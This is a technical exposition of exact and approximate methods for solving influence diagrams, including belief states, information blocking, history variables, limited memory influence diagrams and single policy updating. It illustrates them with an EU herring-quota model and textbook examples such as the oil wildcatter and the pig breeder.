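The stock satisfies the Markov condition: given the present state, the future does not depend on the past. For the fishing model this means

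P(V_{i+1} | V1, FV1, …, V_i, FV_i) = P(V_{i+1} | V_i, FV_i),

together with the requirement that each year's utility depends only on that year's stock and quota. Hansen (2021), in *An integrated approach to solving influence diagrams*, states the condition in this form, for future states and rewards alike. The present quota appears on the right because it is part of what the EU chooses now, not part of the past.

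With the stock observed, every path to U5 from an earlier test, quota or stock passes through V5, with one arrow pointing in and the next pointing out. On the path from the fifth test, both arrows point out of V5. Knowing V5 therefore blocks all these paths. The required past of the fifth quota is V5 alone, and by the same argument that of each earlier quota is the stock of its own year, so the tests become worthless. Each policy has ten scenarios, which makes 50 in the whole strategy instead of 1,010,101,010.

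Let W_i(v) be the best expected utility from year i onward when the stock is v. Then

W_i(v) = max_f [ U_i(v, f) + Σ_v′ P(v′ | v, f) · W_{i+1}(v′) ],

where f is the quota, v′ is next year's stock, and W_6 is zero. Each year takes about a thousand multiplications: ten stocks, ten quotas and ten possible successors. A twenty-year plan costs about four times as much as a five-year plan. Hansen, Shi and Kastrantas (2022), in *Strategy Graphs for Influence Diagrams*, point out that elimination on a problem of this kind, a Markov decision process, never produces a utility table over more than two variables, however many steps there are.

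A weaker condition is enough to stop the growth. Herring take time to mature, so next year's stock might also depend on last year's stock and quota. The required past would then be last year's stock, last year's quota and this year's stock, which gives 1,000 scenarios each year from year two onward. Hansen takes this kind of delay from earlier work by Tatman and Shachter, and notes that elimination finds the three-variable state without anyone reformulating the model. With any fixed delay, the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the delay rather than with the length of the plan.

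In the actual fishing model, the stocks satisfy the Markov condition but the EU cannot see them, and the test results it does see do not satisfy the condition.

### Belief states

A decision maker who cannot observe the state can still compute how likely each state is. The belief state b_i is the probability distribution over the hidden stock V_i given the whole record h_i of tests and quotas up to the i-th test. In the fishing model it is a list of ten probabilities.

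Suppose the EU holds belief b_i, sets quota f and next year sees test result t. The new belief follows in two steps. First, carry the old belief forward through the stock table:

p(v′) = Σ_v P(v′ | v, f) · b_i(v).

In principle both factors should be conditional on the whole record. The record drops out of the first by the Markov condition. In the second, the record is already part of b_i(v), and the new quota cannot change the probability of a stock that came before it. Then apply Bayes' rule to the test, which depends only on the stock of its own year:

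b_{i+1}(v′) = P(t | v′) · p(v′) / Σ_w P(t | w) · p(w).

The denominator is the probability of seeing t, given the old belief and the quota.

A stock with only two levels, high and low, illustrates the rule. It starts at either level with equal probability and stays the same from one year to the next with probability 0.9, whatever the quota. The test is right 80% of the time. If the first test reads low, the belief that the stock is high falls to 0.2, which becomes 0.26 for the following year. If the second test then reads high, the belief rises to 0.58. If both tests read high, the belief after the second is 0.92. The probability that the third test reads high is 0.54 after a low and then a high reading, but 0.70 after two high readings. The latest reading is the same in both cases, so the tests alone are not Markov.

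The belief state replaces the record exactly. Its update uses only the old belief, the quota and the new test. The expected utility of a quota this year is the average of U_i(v, f) weighted by b_i(v), and the chance of each test result next year also comes from the belief. Two records that lead to the same belief therefore have the same expected utility under every plan, so the same plan is best for both. In Hansen's terms, the belief is a sufficient statistic for the history. The fishing problem becomes a Markov decision process whose state is the belief, and the recursion for W_i still holds with beliefs in place of stocks.

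But there are now infinitely many states, because a belief over ten stock levels can be any ten non-negative numbers that sum to one. No table can list them all. Listing only the beliefs that can arise from the starting distribution does not help much, because different records usually lead to different beliefs, and there may be a billion by year five. A perfect test would reduce them to ten, one for each stock level, and with a useless test they would differ only because of the quotas, so the hard problems are those with tests between these extremes.

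### Plans instead of records

Listing plans instead of beliefs avoids this problem. A plan from year i onward consists of a quota for that year and, for each possible result of the next test, a plan from year i + 1 onward. Each plan has an expected utility for each of the ten possible true stocks, and its value at a given belief is the average of these utilities weighted by the belief. The best achievable value at any belief is the maximum of these averages over a finite set of plans, a result Hansen credits to Smallwood and Sondik.

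In year five a plan is just a quota, and its ten numbers are a column of the utility table U5. The 100 numbers in U5 therefore already contain the fifth policy, which took a billion entries as a table over records. The EU updates its belief each year and picks the quota whose column has the highest average, weighted by that belief.

The earlier years are harder. A fourth-year plan combines one of ten possible quotas with a choice among ten fifth-year plans for each of ten test results, which gives 10^11 possible plans. For the third year there are 10^111. In the worst case, the number of plans grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps, faster than the number of records.

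When the method stays practical, it is because most plans are never the best at any belief and can be dropped. Hansen shows this on a standard textbook problem, the oil wildcatter. A site is dry, wet or soaking with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and drilling there pays −70, 50 or 200. For a fee of 10, the wildcatter can first take a seismic test, which reads closed, open or diffuse, with closed the most promising. After a test there are eight plans, one for each set of readings on which to drill. Drilling only on a diffuse reading is worth −42, 15 and 20 in the three states. Drilling on closed or open is worth −28, 35 and 180, which is better in all three, so the first plan can be dropped. Four of the eight survive: never drill, always drill, drill on closed only, and drill on closed or open. Testing and then drilling on closed or open has an expected value of 22.5 after the fee, against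 20 for drilling without a test. A wildcatter with different prior probabilities could reuse the surviving plans' values in each state and would only have to recompute the averages.

In general, a solver uses linear programming to find the useless plans and discards them at intermediate stages, so it never has to build the full set. How many of the 10^11 fourth-year fishing plans would survive depends on the numbers in the tables and can't be determined from the graph alone.

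### Combining tables with beliefs

Standard elimination has to remove all the hidden variables before any decision. Hansen lifts this restriction by letting a utility table hold a set of lists for each combination of observed values. Each list represents one surviving plan and has entries for the states of the hidden variables. The solver can then maximize over a decision while hidden variables are still present. It must still eliminate each decision after every chance variable the decision influences and before everything known when the decision is made.

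In the fishing model, we can now remove variables in the order FV5, V5, T5, FV4, V4, T4 and so on. No table then covers more than one test and one quota. This order reproduces the standard method for partially observable Markov decision processes, while removing all the stocks first reproduces ordinary elimination. *A POMDP Approach to Influence Diagram Evaluation* contains an earlier version of the idea, which removes nodes from the diagram instead of variables from the formula.

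The algorithm can also mix the two approaches, since there are few records near the start of a problem and few plans near the end. A solver for the fishing model could work backward with plans for the last years, then remove the remaining stocks and finish with ordinary tables, since year two has only 1,000 records. Hansen argues that the combined algorithm can always do at least as well as ordinary elimination, because it can switch to ordinary elimination at any point. That depends on choosing a good moment to switch, and he leaves a rule for choosing the order to future work because it is hard to predict how many plans will survive.

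His main test is a robot in a maze of 23 cells. It starts in a random cell, without knowing which one, and has ten moves to reach the goal. Each move succeeds with probability 0.89 and otherwise usually leaves the robot in place. At each step it senses which of the four neighbouring cells are walls. This gives 13 possible observations, some of which are the same in several cells. With four moves and 13 observations per step, there are 52^10 histories, about 1.4 × 10^17. Ordinary elimination could not solve even the last step in many hours. The standard belief-based method solved the whole problem in under a second, using a total of 123 lists for the ten steps, of which only 45 matter from the robot's starting belief.

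That comparison is close to the best case for using beliefs, since the maze is Markov and few plans survive pruning. Hansen also tested a non-Markovian version, in which a robot that hits a wall loses its next move. For this version, his algorithm's table for the last decision has 8,464 numbers, compared with 92 for the original maze and 52^10 for ordinary elimination. He gives no running time for it and warns that the tables for earlier decisions may be much larger.

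### Merging histories that call for the same behaviour

Two records can lead to different beliefs and still have the same best plan, so a decision maker who wants only to act well does not need to distinguish them. Hansen and colleagues use this to write a strategy as a graph. Some nodes stand for observations and have an arrow for each result or group of results. Others stand for decisions, and each has a single arrow for the choice to make. The user follows the arrows, remembering only the current node, and does not have to update any beliefs.

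The solver can merge histories in two ways while keeping the strategy optimal. It can remove variables in an order that makes past observations irrelevant, which creates one node for each surviving plan instead of one for each history. This also speeds up the computation. Otherwise, it can compare each new node with the existing ones and merge those that lead to identical behaviour from then on. This gives a smaller graph but saves no time, because the solver has already created the duplicates. Merging histories whose best plans are only nearly equal shrinks the graph further, with a bounded loss of expected utility.

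| Problem | Ordinary elimination, before simplification | Smallest optimal graph reported | Effect of the new order on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildew in a wheat field: one decision | 21 nodes | 6 nodes | slower |
| Knee replacement: four decisions | 149,695 nodes | 60 nodes | more than ten times faster |
| Maze: ten decisions | no solution after many hours | 58 nodes | solved in a couple of seconds |

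The mildew problem has only 16 possible histories, too few for beliefs to save any work. The knee problem, Arthronet, is a real medical model from a Madrid research group. A surgeon decides whether to implant a prosthesis, whether to order each of two tests for infection, and whether to remove the prosthesis. Infection is the only hidden variable. Ordinary elimination must remove infection first, which makes every earlier observation relevant to every later choice. The new order removes infection ninth, and the first eight steps involve only infection and at most one earlier decision. The solver then generates 162 nodes instead of 149,695.

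Much of the reduction from 149,695 nodes to 60 comes from removing branches that can never occur. Dropping branches for choices the strategy does not make leaves 10,344 nodes, and dropping impossible observations leaves 1,141. Skipping observations that make no difference leaves 892, and merging duplicates leaves 60. The final size also depends on the order in which the solver removes variables observed at the same time, and the average over all permitted orders is a little more than 80 nodes.

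Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's result on stored summaries means that a small graph is not guaranteed, but some problems need little memory. In the maze, the latest observation is enough to pick the next move in every case but one. When the robot senses a wall only to the west, it may be next to the goal or next to a dead end two cells away, and the best move depends on how it got there.

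## Information blocking and history variables

When a problem has no short exact summary of the past, a modeller can solve a slightly different problem that does have one. The textbook chapter *Graphical Languages for Specification of Decision Problems* describes one such method, information blocking, which introduces variables that, once observed, d-separate most of the past from the present decision. The policy then depends only on those variables. The method loses accuracy because the altered diagram doesn't exactly match the situation in which the decision maker will act.

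### Cutting the chain of stocks

In the fishing model, old tests matter because the stocks are unobserved and each has an arrow to the next. To block that path, the chapter deletes the arrow from each stock V_i to V_{i+1}, adds one from the test T_i to V_{i+1}, and keeps the one from the quota FV_i to V_{i+1}. Next year's stock now depends only on this year's test and quota, and the EU knows both.

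The new arrows need a new table, P(V_{i+1} | T_i, FV_i). For the first year, it follows from the table φ(T1, FV1, V2) that the exact solver computes when it sums out V1. Dividing φ by its own sum over next year's stock levels v turns it into a forecast:

P(V2 | T1, FV1) = φ(T1, FV1, V2) / Σ_v φ(T1, FV1, v)

The chapter then uses this forecast table for every later year too.

The stock in the discussion of belief states has two levels. It starts high or low with equal probability and stays at its level each year with probability 0.9, and the test is right 80% of the time. The probability of a high first reading followed by a high stock is 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.37, and the probability of a high first reading followed by a low stock is 0.13. After a high reading, the forecast probability of a high stock is 0.37 / 0.50 = 0.74. By symmetry, it is 0.26 after a low reading. With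 blocking, the decision maker uses these two forecasts every year.

In graph terms, the calculation reverses the arrow from V1 to T1 and then removes V1. *Solution Methods for Decision Graphs*, the textbook's next chapter, gives the general rule for reversing an arrow, in which each node gains the other's parents and Bayes' rule gives the new tables. A solver could continue this process exactly. Reversing the arrow from V2 to T2 and removing V2 would give V3 four parents (T1, FV1, T2 and FV2), and continuing through V4 would give V5 eight. Blocking stops after the first step and copies the result.

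Blocking therefore loses nothing in a two-year plan. The forecast of V2 is exact, and the EU's record in year two contains only T1, FV1 and T2, all of which the blocked policy uses. The approximation starts with the forecast for year three.

### The size of the blocked model

*Solution Methods for Decision Graphs* leaves the comparison of the two fishing models as an exercise. In the blocked model, V_i has arrows from last year's test and quota, has an arrow to this year's test, and shares a utility with this year's quota. Removing V_i therefore involves five variables: V_i, T_{i−1}, FV_{i−1}, T_i and FV_i. Removing V1 involves only three. No two stocks are neighbours, so removing one never increases the number of variables involved in removing the next.

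| | Original model | Blocked model |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the largest clique | 11 | 5 |
| Entries in the largest clique | 100 billion | 100,000 |
| Entries in all cliques | 110 billion | 401,000 |
| Scenarios for the fifth quota | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Scenarios in the whole strategy | 1,010,101,010 | 4,010 |
| Effect of a sixth year on the largest clique | 100 times as many entries | none |

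The fifth quota depends on T4, FV4 and T5. Last year's test and quota give the forecast, and this year's test corrects it. Later in the same chapter, the textbook sums out the stocks and treats the blocked model as a Markov decision process in which each year's policy depends on that year's test alone. That is a further simplification, because last year's reading still changes what this year's reading implies about the stock, as the two-level example showed. Without it, the blocked model is a Markov decision process whose state is the combination of T_{i−1}, FV_{i−1} and T_i, which has 1,000 values.

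Each further year adds 100,000 entries, so a fifty-year plan needs about five million. This linear growth matters for herring because a short plan has its own bias. According to the textbook, the best fifth-year quota in a five-year plan takes no account of the fish left for year six, while a first-year quota should be more cautious. In a fifty-year plan, this end effect has little influence on the first few quotas.

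### Forgotten tests and a borrowed starting point

Blocking makes two separate errors.

Information blocking discards old tests. In the two-level example, the exact forecast probability of a high stock in year three is 0.57 if the first reading was low and the second high, and 0.84 if both were high. The blocked forecast is 0.74 in both cases because it uses only the second reading. Allowing more memory reduces this error. For instance, V_{i+1} could depend on the last two tests and the last two quotas, but the largest clique would then have seven variables and ten million entries, and the fifth policy would have 100,000 scenarios. With m years of memory, the clique has 2m + 3 variables, reaching the exact model's eleven when m is four.

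The blocked model also reuses a table that is correct only for year one. The forecast starts from P(V1), the EU's belief about the stock before any of the planned quotas. By year three that belief is out of date, and too optimistic if fishing has been heavy. Suppose that under a heavy quota, a high stock stays high with probability 0.3 and a low stock recovers with probability 0.1. After one heavy year, the probability of a high stock falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A high reading in year two should then raise it to 0.5, but the reused table gives 0.8.

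Extra memory does not fully fix the problem here, since any table computed once from the opening years and copied forward has the same fault. A separate table for each year would fix it, but the distribution of V3 depends on the first two quotas, which depend on the strategy the solver is trying to find. The modeller could guess a strategy, compute the tables it implies, solve the blocked model and repeat, but this process is not guaranteed to settle on a good strategy.

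In the two-level example with no effect from fishing, the stock is equally likely to be high or low in every year, so the reused table is correct and the only error comes from discarding the tests. This is a special case, because quotas in a fishery are meant to affect the stock.

### Why the blocked model's own value is no guide

The expected utility that a solver reports for the best strategy in the blocked model may be higher than the EU could achieve. Forgetting can't raise expected utility if the world stays the same, but blocking also changes the world being modelled. Taken literally, the blocked diagram implies that a high test reading leads to more herring next year, even if the reading was wrong.

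Two small five-year problems show that the blocked value can be too high or too low. In one, the stock is high or low with equal probability and never changes, whatever the EU does. The EU earns one point in each year that its quota suits the stock, and its yearly test is right 80% of the time. If it can use every past test, it follows the majority, and its chance of being right rises from 0.8 in the first two years to 0.94 in the fifth, for an expected total of 4.33 points. In the blocked model, it can use only the last two tests, which are no better than one because they cancel out when they disagree. The blocked value is 4 points, which is too low.

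In the other problem, the stock is known to start high and the test is useless. A heavy quota on a high stock earns 10 points and permanently destroys the stock. A light quota earns 4 points and leaves the stock high. A destroyed stock earns nothing. The best plan is four light years followed by a heavy one, which earns 26 points. The table for year one gives a low stock after a heavy quota and a high stock after a light one, which is correct when the stock starts high. Reused in year three, the table implies that one year of light fishing restores a destroyed stock. The best strategy for the blocked model therefore alternates heavy and light quotas and earns 10 + 0 + 10 + 0 + 10 = 30 points in that model. This is more than any strategy can earn in the original problem, where the alternating strategy earns 10.

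The blocked value is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the maximum expected utility. To find the value of a blocked strategy, the modeller has to evaluate it in the original model. *Solution Methods for Decision Graphs* calls the network used for this a policy network. Each decision becomes a chance node that follows its policy, while the arrows between stocks and all the original probability tables stay the same. Because no maximizations remain, the solver can eliminate the variables in any order.

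For the fishing model, this takes little computation. The solver moves forward through the years with a 1,000-entry table over the present stock, last year's test and last year's quota, and the five years together take fewer than 100,000 multiplications. The answer is a lower bound on the maximum expected utility, since the EU could follow that strategy and earn that much on average. The same network can also give the probability of a bad outcome, such as a collapsed stock in year five. To judge how much better the best strategy would be, the modeller needs an upper bound or an example small enough to solve exactly.

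The EU can also depart from the blocked strategy as each decision arrives. Jensen and Nielsen stress in their survey that such approximations are meant for the early decisions, not for those whose information the modeller has altered. In year three, the EU has one actual record and can compute its exact belief about the stock from the original model. It can then compare the ten possible quotas in that model, assuming it will use the blocked policies from year four onward. This takes fewer than a million multiplications. On average the result is at least as good as following the blocked strategy throughout, because the blocked quota is always among the ten options. In year five there is no later policy to approximate, so the EU's choice is exactly optimal for its record.

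### History variables

Keeping last year's test and quota is a crude way to summarise the past, because it preserves that year in full detail and nothing from earlier years. The textbook's general technique is to add a history variable with few states that condenses the whole past, and to allow arrows into the next time step only from this variable and the observed variables.

In the fishing model, H_i could have ten states that grade the evidence about the stock from very poor to very good. Each year, a table maps the current grade, test and quota to the next year's grade, and the stock V_i depends on H_i alone. The quota depends on H_i and T_i, so its policy has 100 scenarios, a tenth as many as in the model that keeps last year's test and quota. Yet a poor reading from year one can still lower the grade in year five. The largest cliques have four variables and 10,000 entries. Ordinary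 blocking is the special case in which the history variable has 100 states, one for each combination of last year's test and quota, and the old grade does not affect the new one.

The difficulty now lies in choosing the states and tables. A modeller has to decide what the grades mean and how to update them, and needs the probability of each stock level given each grade. That probability depends on the strategy, as the reused forecast table does.

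In their survey, Jensen and Nielsen recommend looking for a crucial variable that changes over time and that nobody ever observes. Their example has four decisions and two hidden chains, A and B. The decisions and half of the observations are relevant to chain A, so a line of three history variables collects them, and another line does the same for chain B. The hidden chains stay intact and still connect the old observations to the present, so the model also has to drop no-forgetting, as in a limited memory influence diagram. The textbook's version can keep no-forgetting because it cuts the hidden chain, after which the old observations add no information.

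### A belt for long records

A single history variable with the whole record as its parents saves no space, because its table has a column for every possible record. Jensen therefore proposed a belt in his 2008 paper, a chain of history variables in which each variable takes in the previous one and a few new observations. Each table in the belt covers only a few variables. In Jensen's talk, where he calls it a conveyor belt, the number of states grows along the chain because later variables have more to summarise.

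He tried the idea on the three-decision diagram whose largest clique has 6.3 billion entries. There are 48.8 million possible records before the third decision. Even with the exact third policy already in hand, a clique that represents it as a conditional probability table has 250 million entries. A belt of seven history variables, H1 to H7, condenses the record for the third decision, and H7 takes the place of the full record. This is how the sizes compare:

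| Representation of the third policy | Largest clique |
|---|---|
| Exact solution of the diagram | 6,300,000,000 |
| Exact policy, written out as a table | 250,000,000 |
| Belt growing from 10 to 22 states | 1,500,000 |
| Belt growing from 6 to 12 states | 187,000 |

The belt with 22 final states shrinks the largest clique by a factor of about 4,000, and the smaller belt shrinks it by a factor of more than 30,000. Jensen uses the model with the belt to find the second policy. To find the first policy, Jensen also adds a shorter belt for the second decision.

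For each record at the second decision, Jensen requires only that the approximate third policy keep the second decision's options in the right order of expected utility. A belt that often leads to the second-best action in the third step may still lead to the best action in the second, if its mistakes lower the expected utility of each second-step option by about the same amount. But his paper gives no expected utilities for this diagram, so the table above shows only what the belts save, not how much expected utility they lose.

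### Policies with a switch

Jensen's other scheme, conditional decomposition, splits a policy into cases:

if f(X) then g(Y) else h(Z),

where X, Y and Z are different parts of the record, and f is a function that is either true or false. He has in mind an alert. An unmanned vehicle carries on with its mission unless a warning tells it to go back for fuel, and a player follows her own plan unless her opponent is close to winning. In the fishing model, f could be true when the last two tests were both very low. The EU would then follow a recovery rule, and otherwise an ordinary one.

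The saving comes from never combining the three parts of the record in one table. In the three-decision diagram, Jensen lets f depend on three observations, and g and h each on three others plus the two earlier decisions. The three functions have 125, 3,125 and 3,125 scenarios, or 6,375 in all, instead of 48.8 million. The largest clique then has 3.9 million entries, or 165,000 if g and h ignore the earlier decisions.

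Someone who knows the right split from experience can solve one diagram with f set to true and another with f set to false. In a network with several decisions, the two rules become two nodes, each with an extra state for "no decision", and f determines which one takes effect. If the policy does not split this way, the split is an approximation, and the modeller has to find one that fits.

### Learning the summary from samples

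When nobody knows how to fill in the tables of a belt or a split policy, Jensen learns them from data he generates from the diagram. The most direct method in his talk is to sample a record, solve the decision for it, and store the record with its best choice in a database of correct decisions. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm then estimates the unknown tables from these data, which lack values for the history variables. EM alternates between estimating the missing values from the current tables and refitting the tables to those estimates.

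Solving the diagram once for every sample may take too long, so Jensen also uses what he calls the poor man's version, based on a 1988 idea of Gregory Cooper's. Replace the decision with a chance node that takes every option with equal probability. Replace the utility with a two-state node U, whose probability of being 1 is the utility rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then fix U at 1. By Bayes' rule,

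P(D | U = 1, e) is proportional to EU(D | e),

where e is the record. The best option is the one that appears most often among the samples for that record, so the samples carry information about the policy although nobody has solved anything.

This method can pick the wrong option when two are nearly tied. The farmer with fifty cows expects $99.93 from pouring the milk without a test and $98 from throwing it away. In samples with U fixed at 1, pouring appears 50.5% of the time. With 10,000 samples, throwing it away would appear more often than pouring about one time in six. Fixing U at 1 also makes records with good prospects more common in the data than in reality, so a fishery's learned policy would rest on fewer samples from its lean years.

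Jensen tested the method on one decision with four options and three observations, X, Y and Z, each with two states. The correct policy uses Z as the switch: if Z is true, X decides between the options a1 and a2, and otherwise Y decides between a3 and a4. He drew 10,000 samples by the poor man's version and tried three structures:

- With the right split, the learned functions were close to the true ones. After he rounded each table to its most probable entry, all eight decisions were correct.
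- With X as the switch, and Z and Y as the inputs to the two rules, five of the eight were correct.
- With two history variables, of three and four states, the correct option had the highest probability in all eight cases.

A policy with X as the switch can get at most five of the eight cases right. A rule that uses only Z can be right in at most three of the four cases where X is true, and a rule that uses only Y in two of the four where X is false. The learning step reached this maximum, so the three errors came from the structure.

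The order in which observations enter a belt also affects how many states it needs. If Z and X enter first, three states are enough: Z true with X true, Z true with X false, and Z false. If X and Y enter first, the belt needs a state for each of their four combinations, because Z determines which of the two is relevant and its value is not yet known.

The experiments use a problem with eight scenarios, which is small enough not to need approximation. Each scenario had over a thousand samples on average, whereas 10,000 samples could cover only a tiny part of the 48.8 million records in the three-decision diagram. Jensen supplied the structure and the number of states, and says he knows no way to find them except trial and error. The experiments also involve a single decision, so they cannot test whether errors in a late policy distort an earlier one. Jensen left tests on real diagrams and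 a comparison with limited memory diagrams to future work.

### Memory without changing the world

*Influence Diagrams With Memory States* (Wu, Kumar and Zilberstein, 2011) addresses several of these gaps. Its method adds a memory node with k states before every decision except the first and determines the arrows by an automatic rule. Each memory node depends on the previous memory node and the newest information that the next decision will no longer see directly. In the fishing model, the quota in year i would depend on the memory, last year's quota and this year's test. With ten memory states, that makes 1,000 scenarios, as many as in the blocked model, but the stocks keep their arrows and original tables.

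The new diagram reduces the decision maker's memory but leaves the world unchanged, so she can obtain the expected utility of any strategy in it. Its maximum expected utility is therefore a lower bound on the maximum under no-forgetting. The two maxima are equal if each record has its own memory state, but the number of states needed then grows exponentially again.

The method learns what to put into memory and how to act on it at the same time. Like Jensen's method, it turns each utility into a two-state variable, so that maximising the probability of a reward of 1 is equivalent to maximising expected utility. Both methods use EM, but this one computes the necessary probabilities exactly in a junction tree instead of sampling. EM can stop at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere.

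Wu and colleagues compared their method, limited to two memory states per node, with an exact algorithm by Cooper. On random diagrams with 40 or 60 chance nodes and up to eight decisions, the loss was at most 1.6% of the maximum expected utility. With eight decisions and 40 chance nodes, the exact algorithm took 264 seconds and the approximation took 1.3 seconds. With nine decisions, the exact algorithm ran out of memory. On diagrams built from two existing Bayesian networks, with 13 to 18 decisions, the loss was at most 1.5%.

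These losses are small, but they are percentages of total expected utility, and adding 100 to every utility would shrink them without changing any decision. The comparison also lacks a version with no memory, so we can't tell whether the two states helped much or the past hardly mattered in these diagrams.

They designed another test as an extreme case in which the past matters a great deal. An event has 50 equally likely values, and the decision maker has 50 options but sees only a memory node. For each value, one randomly selected option gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, so perfect memory would earn 1. With four memory states, the learned policy earned 0.25, which is more than 4/50 because several values can share the same winning option. With 26 states it earned 0.74, and more states added almost nothing. Fifty states are enough to record the event perfectly, but EM still stopped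 at a local optimum short of 1.

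## Limited memory: removing information links

Memory states restrict what the decision maker can recall without changing the fish stocks or their tables. The simplest way to do the same thing is for the modeller to specify exactly which variables each decision maker knows and remove every other information link, which adds no nodes.

Lauritzen and Nilsson introduced the limited memory influence diagram, or LIMID, in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (2001). It has the same nodes and tables as an ordinary influence diagram but drops the no-forgetting assumption, so the policy for a decision can use only the variables with arrows into that decision. The decisions don't need a complete order either, so a LIMID can also represent several people who share a goal but not their information. *Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations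 and heuristics* (Hankimaa, Herrala and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of several agents guarding against an unknown load. Each agent reads only its own sensor and decides whether to act without hearing from the others.

Information blocking cuts the arrows between the stocks, whereas a LIMID keeps those arrows and all the original probability tables and only restricts which strategies are allowed. The value of any LIMID strategy, even a poor one, is therefore a lower bound on the full-memory optimum, unlike the value reported for a blocked model.

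### The fishing quotas with a short memory

Suppose that when the EU sets a quota, it recalls only last year's quota and the tests from this year and the previous two years. The first quota then has 10 information scenarios, the second has 1,000, and each later one has 10,000. The whole strategy has 31,010 entries instead of 1,010,101,010, and each further year adds 10,000.

The cliques shrink as well. The solver works on a LIMID with some policy in place for every decision, as in a policy network, so it can remove variables in any order, including year by year from the start:

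| Removed | Variables handled together | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | V1, V2, T1, FV1 | 10^4 |
| FV1 | V2, T1, T2, FV1, FV2 | 10^5 |
| V2 | V2, V3, T1, T2, FV2 | 10^5 |
| FV2, then T1 | V3, T1–T3, FV2, FV3 | 10^6 |
| V3 | V3, V4, T2, T3, FV3 | 10^5 |
| FV3, then T2 | V4, T2–T4, FV3, FV4 | 10^6 |
| V4 | V4, V5, T3, T4, FV4 | 10^5 |
| everything left | V5, T3–T5, FV4, FV5 | 10^6 |

The cliques have 3.41 million entries in total, compared with 110 billion for the exact solution. A sixth year would add 1.1 million entries. Every other order also produces a clique of at least six variables, because the third quota shares a policy table with four remembered variables, and the chain of stocks connects all five.

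If the EU recalled only last year's test and quota and this year's test, as in the blocked model, the largest clique would have five variables and 100,000 entries. The blocked model's largest clique is the same size, so keeping the stocks connected takes no extra space. Keeping them connected also removes one of blocking's two errors, the reuse of the first year's forecast table, because in a LIMID the probability of each stock level in year three follows from the first two policies.

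Removing information links makes the best policy for one year depend on the policies for the others, a difficulty that no-forgetting avoids. In year five the EU recalls the third test but not the third quota, so what a high third reading implies about the stock depends on the quota that the third policy sets after such a reading. The solver can't find either the third or the fifth policy first, because each depends on the other.

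### Single policy updating

Lauritzen and Nilsson's way around this is to start with any strategy and improve one policy at a time. The procedure, single policy updating, has four steps:

1. Give every decision a policy, for instance one that picks each option with equal probability.
2. Choose one decision and discard its policy, leaving all the others as they are.
3. Find the best policy for that decision given the others, and put it in place.
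4. Move on to the next decision. Stop when a full round of updates no longer raises the expected utility.

The third step is easy because the expected utility of a strategy Δ is a weighted sum of the entries in any one of its policies. Write δ(d | s) for the probability that the policy picks option d in scenario s. Then

EU(Δ) = Σ_s Σ_d δ(d | s) · c(d, s),

where c(d, s) adds up, over every course of events that contains s and d, its utility times its probability under the chance tables and the other policies. None of the c(d, s) depends on δ. The best policy therefore picks, in each scenario, the option with the highest c(d, s), and the solver can treat the scenarios separately.

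To update the fifth quota, the solver removes that quota's policy table from the last clique, gathers results from the other cliques, and sums out V5. This leaves 100,000 numbers, ten for each scenario, and the solver picks the largest for each scenario. For the fourth quota, it only has to pass results from the last clique to the one containing that quota's scenarios, because the results from earlier years are still valid. A round of five updates goes through the chain of cliques about twice and takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer.

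Lauritzen and Nilsson illustrate the procedure with the example of a pig breeder. A pig has a disease in the first month with probability 0.1. Each month a vet tests it, and the breeder can pay 100 kroner for an injection. The test is positive for 80% of ill pigs and 10% of healthy ones. Without an injection, a healthy pig falls ill by the next month with probability 0.2 and an ill one stays ill with probability 0.9. With an injection, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5. After three such decisions the breeder sells the pig, for 1,000 kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it is not. He keeps no records, so he knows only the pig's age and the latest test result.

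| Update | Policy after the update | Expected earnings (kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | inject or not at random, every month | 644 |
| Month 3 | inject after a positive test | 667 |
| Month 2 | inject after a positive test | 690 |
| Month 1 | never inject | 727 |
| Second round | no change | 727 |

In the first month, with the later policies in place, never injecting is worth 727 kroner, against 718 for injecting after a positive test and 653 for always injecting. The disease is still rare then, and a pig that tests positive has it with probability only 0.47. Under the final strategy, that probability is 0.77 by the third month. Comparing all 64 of the breeder's possible strategies shows that none does better than 727. With full records, he could earn 729.

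The procedure always stops. An update can't lower the expected utility, because the old policy is one of the candidates. A solver that changes a policy only for a strict improvement never returns to a strategy it has left. Since there are finitely many deterministic strategies, the solver eventually reaches one that no change to a single policy can improve.

### Why it can stop too early

Such a strategy may still be far from the best one. Mauá and colleagues illustrate this with a game. Several people in separate rooms take turns deciding whether to add a ball to an urn or remove one. Nobody knows how many balls are in the urn or what the others have done. The urn holds at most two balls, so adding a third has no effect. If someone tries to remove a ball from an empty urn, the organisers put in two. The group wins if the urn is empty at the end.

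Suppose there are two players and the urn starts with two balls. If both plan to add a ball, they lose. If only the first player switches to removing, the second puts the ball back. If only the second player switches, one ball remains. Changing one player's plan doesn't help, so single policy updating stops at once with a winning probability of zero, even though the players would always win if both removed a ball.

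If the solver starts from coin flips instead and updates the second player first, it finds the winning strategy. The first player's coin flip leaves one or two balls with equal probability, so the second player wins half the time by removing and never by adding. The second player's policy becomes "remove", and then the first player's does too.

Lauritzen and Nilsson recommend random starting policies, and the fishing model shows another reason for them. If the current fourth policy never sets a heavy quota, every fifth-year scenario with a heavy fourth quota has probability zero. All its c(d, s) are then zero, so the solver may choose any fifth quota. When the solver later considers a heavy fourth quota, it evaluates that option using these arbitrary fifth quotas, and a good option may look bad. A policy that gives every quota some probability avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee the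 best strategy.

### Soluble diagrams

For some diagrams, one pass of updates does guarantee a globally optimal strategy. Lauritzen and Nilsson call a decision extremal if, given that decision and the variables known when it is made, the utilities it can affect are d-separated from all other decisions and the variables known at them. An extremal decision has the same best policy whatever the other policies are. A diagram is soluble if the solver can repeatedly find an extremal decision, solve it and turn it into a chance node until no decisions are left. The resulting strategy is globally optimal.

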